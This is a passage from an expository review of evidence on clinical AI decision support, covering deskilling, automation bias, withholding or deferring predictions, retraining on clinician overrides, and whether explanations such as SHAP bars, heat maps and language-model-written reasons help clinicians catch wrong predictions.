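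The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to the HMP Global Learning Network. After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

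The study was observational, so other changes could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that the heavier workload might be responsible. The drop was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. We would expect this if some of those high rates had been partly luck, though the researchers found it surprising.

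A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
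|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. Their later rate of 36.3% is weak evidence of a lasting improvement, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase and the figure mostly reflects the other four. After adjustment, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For experienced doctors the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a modest loss of skill but not with one as large as the Polish study found.

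The two studies counted different growths, and some of the Norwegian doctors had used the software for only about 100 procedures, which may be too few for a skill to fade. Learning with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with the software later did better colonoscopies, but it compared only six doctors. Deskilling is therefore a reasonable worry more than an established effect. None of these studies tested whether doctors who use risk scores become worse at recognising which patients are deteriorating.

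### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians follow wrong predictions, one remedy is not to show them. In selective prediction, the software estimates which of its outputs are unreliable, withholds them, and asks the clinician to decide alone. (Explaining the outputs is a different remedy, with its own body of evidence.)

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or a combination of them. They diagnosed the cause and decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition, rather than predicting outcomes. They did three cases without AI and then six with it, and in three of those six the AI was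 wrong about at least one condition. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw a message that the AI "defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones.

The results below cover only the predictions that the software withheld or would have withheld.

| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
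| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of lost accuracy. It prevented nearly all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw misleading predictions.

How much withholding unreliable predictions helps depends on how harmful a missed treatment is. Suppose there are 100 treatments that patients need and 100 that they don't, and count each unneeded treatment given as one unit of harm. If a missed treatment is equally harmful, showing the unreliable predictions adds 25 units compared with using no AI, and withholding them removes 13 of those 25. If a missed treatment is nine times as harmful, showing them adds 105 units, and withholding them removes 5 of those 105. Jabbour and colleagues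 note that undertreatment may well be the worse mistake in respiratory failure.

They suggest two reasons for the extra misses. Clinicians may read "defers to you" as a hint that the patient doesn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming they understood it didn't mean that. Or clinicians may neglect those conditions because the ones with a visible prediction come to mind more easily. Tiredness might also have contributed, since the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before recovered their full accuracy, with only slightly more misses than without AI. That suggests training could help, but there were only 78 of them, and they were older and more likely to be physicians.

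The test was also easier for the software than hospital use would be. The researchers used the known correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so they hid all the wrong ones and only a few correct ones. In a hospital, the software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and it would still show some of them.

### Switching the model off for some patients

A hospital can also audit the model's past performance, find a group of patients for whom it performs poorly, such as those on dialysis, and suppress its predictions for that group. This doesn't require the model to flag individual predictions as likely errors. Wang and colleagues proposed AI suppression as a remedy for automation bias in a 2023 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. Jabbour and colleagues list that paper among the studies that tested such methods by simulation.

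These simulations combine decisions that clinicians and the model made separately. They assume that when the software gives no output, clinicians will decide as if they had never had it. The respiratory failure experiment suggests that this assumption is too optimistic.

Withholding a model's output would cause more trouble when the output is an alert. A sepsis model normally shows nothing for low-risk patients, so a patient whose alerts the hospital has suppressed looks the same as one with a low predicted risk. A nurse might relax when she should be more careful. The hospital would need to tell staff that the model does not cover this patient, and then check how they respond.

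Audits of small groups are also imprecise. If a model caught 10 of 20 sepsis cases among dialysis patients, its true sensitivity for them could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A hospital relying on that audit could easily switch off a model that was working, or keep one that wasn't.

### Sending each case to the model or to the clinician

A deferral rule assigns each case to the clinician, the AI, or both. Agarwal and colleagues developed one for the X-rays in their experiment. They used the data to estimate how accurate the radiologist alone, the AI alone, and the radiologist with AI would be at each level of the AI's prediction. They then chose the best arrangement for each case, taking into account the cost of the radiologist's time.

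For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. This fits their other results, which showed that a radiologist adds little when the AI is confident that a condition is absent, and that seeing the AI's prediction makes the radiologist perform worse when the AI is unsure. They also calculated that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment. The rule therefore partly compensates for errors that training might reduce.

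Nobody has shown that the rule works in practice, because the researchers calculated its results rather than running it on new cases. A radiologist who receives only the cases that are difficult for the AI would also infer something from receiving them, just as clinicians seemed to infer something from "defers to you". Jabbour and colleagues cite one encouraging test, in wildlife conservation, where deferral reduced the harm from an inaccurate AI. In that study, people saw either all of the AI's predictions or none, which may be easier to understand than a partly blank screen.

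Hospital alerts already work as a crude deferral rule. Below the alert threshold, the model alone in effect decides that a patient needs no special attention. Above it, a clinician decides after seeing the model's warning, which was rarely the best arrangement for the X-rays. A hospital could try combining deferral with another remedy by having a clinician assess each flagged patient before seeing the score.

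### Judging first

Clinicians who write down their own estimate before they see the model's have to consider the patient's facts for themselves. Xu, a researcher interviewed in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, said that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer doesn't seem to be enough to make people catch its errors. Participants in the X-ray feedback study recorded their own diagnosis first, and wrong answers from the AI still made them less accurate. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read each case without the AI before reading it with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of reading affected diagnostic quality.

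Asking clinicians for their own estimate first may also encourage under-reliance. The transplant clinicians did this, and then adjusted their estimates too little towards those of a far more accurate model. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. When a model is much better than its users, this could reduce accuracy overall.

The first judgment must also be kept from the model, at least if it is a language model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of such models on difficult published cases, with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses attached. When the list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than without a list. When the list omitted it, they included it 5.4 points less often. Some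 models also repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had proposed. A doctor who shares a mistaken theory with a model and then gets it back may take this for independent confirmation. Ordinary risk models aren't given a doctor's theories, but their predictions can still reflect those theories through what the doctor orders, as the models built from billing records showed.

Even if recording a first judgment doesn't improve the decision, it gives the hospital a written forecast to compare with the model's, including for patients who never triggered an alert. Recording takes a few seconds or minutes per patient, but hospitals could limit this by asking for forecasts on only a random sample of patients.

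### Learning from logged overrides

Hospitals can use their records of overrides in two ways, and the safer one is to audit the model. If clinicians keep rejecting predictions for the same kind of patient, someone can read the charts and find out why. In the Cleveland study of discharge from intensive care, reviewers traced 25 disagreements to missing data on things like dialysis and oxygen. Repairing the data feed would fix that problem better than any change to the model's weights.

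The riskier use is to retrain the model on the clinicians' responses. Singh and colleagues propose treating each override as a choice between the system's recommendation and the clinician's alternative. Their formula for the chance that the clinician prefers the alternative is

P = σ(β × [value of the alternative − value of the recommendation])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β rises with the clinician's skill in that area of medicine. If the alternative is better by one unit, a skilled clinician with a β of 2 would choose it 88% of the time, while a less skilled one with a β of 0.2 would choose it 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The system therefore learns much more from the skilled clinician's overrides.

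This weighting is meant to keep the system from dropping correct advice because many clinicians feel unable to carry it out. Agreement can also mislead, since a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought provides almost no evidence of whether they were good. To apply the weighting, the system has to estimate each clinician's skill from the same records it uses to judge its recommendations, so an error in judging one can cause an error in judging the other.

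Retraining a model on clinicians' responses can also build their errors into it. TREWS users were more likely to dismiss true sepsis alerts in the evening and overnight. In a hypothetical example, 30 of every 100 alerts are for patients with sepsis at any hour, but clinicians confirm 24 of the 30 by day and only 18 at night. A model retrained with confirmation as the definition of sepsis would predict a risk of 24% for the daytime patients and 18% for the night-time ones. With an alert threshold of 20%, the night-time alerts would stop. Clinicians would then have no alerts to confirm at night, so the next round of training data would include even fewer confirmed cases.

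A log of the physicians' choices in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues would have been similarly misleading. The physicians gave a useless drug to 78% of the patients for whom the AI recommended it and to 37% of the others. A system trained on those choices would have become more confident in a false classification.

Developers can reduce this risk by training models on patient outcomes instead of clinicians' responses to alerts, although treatment changes those outcomes. They can also ask independent reviewers to check a random sample of charts, including some where the clinician accepted the alert and some where there was no alert. The reviewers shouldn't see the model's prediction or the clinician's response, since either could sway them.

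## Do explanations help clinicians decide when to override?

Explanations are meant to tell clinicians why the model rated a patient as high-risk, which hiding doubtful predictions or asking clinicians to judge first doesn't do. If a doctor sees that a sepsis alert is based on a lactate result she knows is wrong, she has a good reason to dismiss it. She has a good reason to act if the alert is based on something she overlooked.

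Explanations improve override decisions only if they lead clinicians to follow correct predictions more often or wrong ones less often, and the gain on one is larger than any loss on the other. An explanation that makes clinicians follow all predictions more often, whether correct or wrong, only makes the model more persuasive and doesn't help them decide when to override it.

### How the main methods work

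Feature attribution assigns each of the patient's measurements a share of the prediction. The stars in TREWS are a simple version that resets one value at a time to the average. This method works badly when measurements matter more in combination than individually.

Suppose a sepsis model gives a patient with average values a risk of 10%. A high lactate alone raises the risk to 20%, low blood pressure alone raises it to 16%, and the two together raise it to 38%. A fever always adds 2 points. A patient with all three has a risk of 40%, which is 30 points above average. Replacing the lactate with an average value lowers the risk by 22 points, doing the same for blood pressure lowers it by 18, and for temperature by 2. These add up to 42 points, not 30, because this method counts the extra 12 points from the combination twice, once for lactate and once for blood pressure.

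Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint payoff among players. The software starts from the average patient, adds the real measurements one at a time in every possible order, and averages each measurement's contribution.

| Order | Lactate adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate before blood pressure | 10 points | 18 points |
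| Blood pressure before lactate | 22 points | 6 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16 points | 12 points |

With the 2 points for fever, the shares add up to the correct total, 10 + 16 + 12 + 2 = 40. SHAP, a widely used method, shows these shares as bars of different lengths. Twenty measurements can be put in more than two quintillion orders, so the software usually estimates the averages or takes shortcuts. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions.

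The bars are easy to misread. If the doctor learns that the lactate came from a mislabelled tube, she would do better to correct the value and run the model again than to subtract the lactate bar's 16 points. Subtracting them gives a risk of 24%, but the model would give this patient a risk of 18% with an average lactate. A bar also doesn't show what treatment would achieve. Paracetamol might bring down the fever without lowering the risk.

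Heat maps are the usual form of attribution for images. The software measures how much the output would change if each part of the image changed slightly, and colours the parts with the largest effect. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that these maps show which parts of an image affected the output, but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over the lower lung could mean that the model detected pneumonia, or fluid from heart failure.

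Other methods show the clinician similar past cases, so the new image can be compared directly with old ones. If the software retrieves only cases that share the predicted diagnosis, they will seem to support the prediction even when it is wrong. If it retrieves the closest cases whatever their diagnosis, the clinician can also see how often similar patients had a different one. A related method, the counterfactual, gives a small difference in the patient's data that would have changed the prediction, such as a lactate below a certain level.

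Language models can also write the explanation in ordinary sentences. Sometimes one program makes the prediction and a separate language model writes a case for it. Even when the same language model gives both the diagnosis and the reasons, the steps it writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

### Why a good explanation can accompany a wrong prediction

An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. Neither property makes the prediction correct. In the example of the mislabelled tube, the patient doesn't have a high lactate, but the model received a high value. The bar chart is faithful because it correctly shows that lactate contributed most to the alert. It is also plausible, because a high lactate is a recognised warning sign in sepsis.

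An explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its prediction. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. A doctor who checks only whether the highlighted features look sensible would approve of these models.

A faithful explanation helps clinicians most when it seems implausible. In the pneumonia data, intensive treatment had made patients with asthma look low-risk, so an explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have given a doctor a reason to distrust the prediction. But a surprising explanation doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because the pattern may be real but unknown to doctors. Clinicians need some knowledge of their own to tell a real pattern from an error.

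### Showing the reasons for a risk score

Very few experiments have tested explanations with a model that predicts patient outcomes. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports one that used CORONET, a tool for patients with both cancer and COVID-19. CORONET predicts how severe the COVID-19 will be on a scale from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge for scores below 1.

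Twenty-three health professionals decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw only the tool's score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw SHAP bars and a chart of earlier patients' scores and outcomes. Each set included one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended discharging. Both needed admission because of their recent chemotherapy, but the tool doesn't account for emergencies caused by cancer treatment.

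Of the 23 professionals, 15 (65%) followed the wrong recommendation without the explanation and 11 (48%) did with it. This is encouraging, but the two figures are for different patients, everyone saw the cases in the same order, and a difference of four people could easily be chance.

The bars in an explanation can show only the measurements that the model uses, so clinicians have to notice for themselves any emergency that those measurements don't cover. Thirteen of the 23 professionals said the explanations made no difference to their understanding of when and why the tool was wrong, and four said the explanations made their understanding worse.

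The explanations may have affected how carefully people thought. When professionals saw the bars, they took a median of 38 seconds over decisions that agreed with the tool and 84 seconds over those that didn't, compared with 48 and 61 seconds without the bars. Wysocki and colleagues see signs of both quick acceptance and longer reflection. Practice could also explain the faster agreement, because the cases with explanations always came second. Of the 23, 22 said they wanted such a tool to show how uncertain its recommendation was, slightly more than wanted to know which features had contributed.

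### The first larger experiments

The other experiments concern treatment or diagnosis, so they are indirect evidence about risk scores. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each made five choices without advice and 12 with it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made a third of it wrong.

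The advice came with no explanation, a placebo explanation, four facts from the patient's history, or prescribing rules of thumb. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and a clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs she chose. Without advice, clinicians' accuracy was 0.357.

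| Explanation shown with the advice | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct advice helped clinicians little, whatever explanation came with it. Wrong advice made their choices worse on average, and they scored lowest when it came with facts from the patient's history. That was the only type of explanation with which wrong advice led to significantly worse choices than no advice. Showing that the explanation itself did harm, as people often cite this result to do, requires a comparison with wrong advice that had no explanation, and that difference (0.262 against 0.298) could be chance. The experiment better supports the weaker conclusion that none of these explanations protected clinicians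 from bad advice.

The clinicians also could not learn how reliable the advice was, because the researchers told them that each recommendation came from a different model. Someone who uses the same tool every day might learn when its explanations are worth reading.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations using a model they had deliberately biased. The 457 participants, who were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, diagnosed the causes of patients' respiratory failure, as in the group's later test of selective prediction. Half saw only the AI's predictions. The other half also saw heat maps laid over the chest X-rays, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

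Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points (95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2). They didn't come close to removing the harm, but the data can't rule out a worthwhile partial benefit, so the paper's conclusion that they did not mitigate the harm is too strong.

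### Doses in intensive care

Doctors in intensive care choose doses, so they can move part of the way towards a recommendation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's suggestion influenced the doses doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. Nicolson and colleagues point out that, in the same study, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. A hospital that chooses an explanation based on staff preference could therefore pick one that has no effect on their decisions.

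A follow-up, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), studied doctors in a simulation suite. They examined a mannequin and the records of six simulated sepsis patients. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked how much fluid and vasopressor to give over the next hour. Doctors made a first decision, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with several kinds of explanation, and decided again.

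The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look noticeably more at the explanations for the unsafe ones. They seem to have recognised a strange dose from the dose itself. An explanation can't help much if the doctor doesn't turn to it when something looks wrong. However, eye movements don't show how much the doctors took in from what they looked at.

It is also hard to say which of these decisions are right. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation with six sepsis patients, doctors with the same information chose widely different first doses. They changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. A change towards the AI might have been a correction for one doctor and a mistake for another.

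A more recent experiment suggests that doctors can sometimes reject bad advice when they get little more than the advice itself. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on six difficult cases. Always following the AI would have produced the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions, but physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3%. Those who got less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, did so in only 42.9%, so giving doctors more to reason about doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

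### When some clinicians gain and others lose

Nicolson and colleagues tested explanations with ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians made their estimates first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and an explanation. The model compares parts of an image with parts of its training images. Its explanation amounts to "this looks like a 30-week fetus", with the matching images and a heat map. Unlike SHAP bars, this explanation shows a comparison that the model uses to make its prediction.

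| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates that agreed with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The prediction clearly helped. Explanations brought a further gain and a small rise in appropriate reliance (relying on the model when it was more accurate than the clinician and not when it was less accurate), but neither change was statistically significant. With ten participants, only a large effect would have been detectable. The researchers also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. But the explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the 1.4-day gain.

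Individual reactions varied widely around these averages. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. The participants who said the explanations had helped them were mostly the ones whose estimates had improved, which conflicts with the result from intensive care. But nothing the researchers measured before the explanation stage, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital would have to let people try the explanations to find out.

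The model's average error was 9.4 days, so every clinician could have done well by copying its estimates. The clinicians also weren't trained to judge fetal age by eye, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead. Explanations might matter more where the clinician and the model are closer in skill and each is right in some cases where the other is wrong.

### Explanations written by a language model

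Fluent text could be easier to use than a bar chart or a heat map, but also more misleading. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared types of explanation in two experiments on skin conditions, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. One group of participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Three other groups also saw one type of explanation each, either a heat map, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or reasons written by a language model.

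In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images each person saw. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
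| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and written reasons had the largest effect. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held at any error rate, written reasons would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, even though they would make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

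In one example, the AI called a benign mole a melanoma, and the language model wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and this mole did look abnormal. The explanation used real features of the mole to support the wrong answer, so someone who checked the text against the picture would have found that it matched.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list to choose from. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised that by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7. Zewe's MIT article on the work, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. That is true of the averages,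 but the 8.1-point difference may be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better.

Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, but this may be because people who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. The experiment could hardly have detected harm, so it is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' view that expertise protected the physicians. Better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the same task were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. The order of events mattered even for physicians. When they saw the AI's answer and written reasons before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

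One apparent benefit of written reasons was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). That could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague, even if the reasons don't improve the diagnosis.

### Does it matter how the text is arranged?

The format of a written explanation may matter as much as whether one is given. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with few or no reasons, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

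| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Language model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists who followed the model when its diagnosis and reasons were both wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 7.2 percentage points ahead of the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. Their data don't support that conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a single diagnosis, because radiologists in both groups overrode the model about 70% of the time when it was wrong. The model was also right in about one more case in 20 when asked to reason step by step, which alone could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

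The researchers tried to correct for this by adjusting statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did better than the single diagnosis. They also ran a test on only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, and found no significant effect. This second test used fewer cases and dropped those where the AI made the most difference, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

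A familiar and sensible format can make wrong advice harder to reject, and the ranked list is the clearest example. Doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, yet radiologists who saw one accepted its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the reasons given for it were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others.

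### A case where heat maps helped

The result most favourable to explanations comes from an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Hatherley and colleagues report that radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the AI's predictions. Those with heat maps were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues use the result to defend post hoc explanations on ethical grounds.

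Differences between the tasks may explain why heat maps helped here but did so little against the biased model of respiratory failure. A lesion is in a particular place, so a heat map shows the radiologist where to look, and she can then see whether anything is there. Finding the cause of respiratory failure requires information about the whole patient, and a highlighted area on the X-ray provides little of it. If so, explanations help when they point to something that the clinician can check quickly and that would show whether the model is right.

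A risk score sometimes allows such a check. A doctor who sees that one extreme potassium result accounts for most of a patient's predicted risk can repeat the test. But if 30 slightly abnormal values each contribute a little, she has no single result to check. Nobody has directly tested this difference with outcome predictions.

The clinician's skill may also matter. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which annotations on X-rays improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors but not clearly that of radiologists, who had less to gain from being shown where to look.

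### What clinicians like and what keeps patients safe

Many studies measure something easier to assess than whether clinicians override correctly, such as whether they find an explanation clear or say they trust the model. Of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations increased trust. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians had trusted the model too little. In one of the ten, clinicians accepted more recommendations when given explanations but were no better at recognising the wrong ones.

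Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI for medical images. The results look good except on safety.

| What the studies measured | Studies that tested it explicitly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
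| Whether they trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 |
| Whether their decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| Whether explanations reduced automation bias or other risks | 6 | 2 |

In both studies with a positive result for safety, the researchers had designed the explanations specifically to make clinicians question the AI, for example by presenting arguments for opposing answers. In another of the six studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the classifications that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Six studies are too few to estimate how often explanations cause harm, but good ratings for clarity can't replace a test with wrong predictions.

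The count of 23 studies with better decisions may also overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of them compared explained AI with no AI at all. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, so the prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. In the only study that tried such a system on patients in real time, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

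### Pooling the experiments

The best estimate of what explanations add to an AI's predictions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments on tasks with right and wrong answers. Across 7,706 participants, it compares people who saw both predictions and explanations with people who saw only the predictions.

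Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). With a gain of that size, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People who had both predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

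Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because effects were larger in experiments with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated each experiment's risk based on problems such as unclear randomisation and excluded participants. The gain was 0.28 in experiments at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.14). By type of explanation, the gain was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

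The meta-analysis covers experiments from many fields, so most of the participants were probably not clinicians. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations. This design is common in medicine because clinicians are hard to recruit, and the antidepressant, CORONET and ultrasound experiments all used it. A specialist checking a heat map for a lung lesion could well gain more from an explanation than the average participant in an online experiment, and a tired doctor reading a risk score could gain less.

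Average accuracy also combines the effect of explanations when the AI is right with their effect when it is wrong, and these matter separately for overrides. In the mole experiment, written reasons produced the largest average gain of any format, but also the largest loss when the AI was wrong. Haag's analysis doesn't separate correct advice from wrong advice, so a small average gain could occur whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors or make them miss those errors with more confidence.

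## Does making a model explainable cost accuracy?

Explanations added to an opaque model's predictions improve people's decisions only slightly on average. A hospital could instead choose an inherently interpretable model, whose full calculation staff can read. The usual objection is that readable models predict less accurately, which *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common assumption. If that were true, a hospital that chose a readable model could see how it worked but would miss some deaths that an opaque model would have predicted.

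### The model that learned asthma was protective

The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the data through layers of calculations that nobody can usefully read. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted measurements.

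The project also tried a less accurate method that produced if–then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the project wanted to use the predictions to decide who could stay out of hospital, and an asthmatic patient sent home because of a low predicted risk would not get the intensive care that had kept the risk low.

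The researchers assumed that the neural networks, trained on the same kind of records, had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the neural networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, a neural network might have learned to recommend against admitting them, and nobody would have noticed. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

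Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, to see whether a readable model still had to be less accurate. Their generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement, had an AUROC of 0.858. Two opaque methods that combine many decision trees had 0.846 and 0.849, and logistic regression had 0.843. They left out the original neural network, but it had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this dataset, so it would have been roughly level with the additive model.

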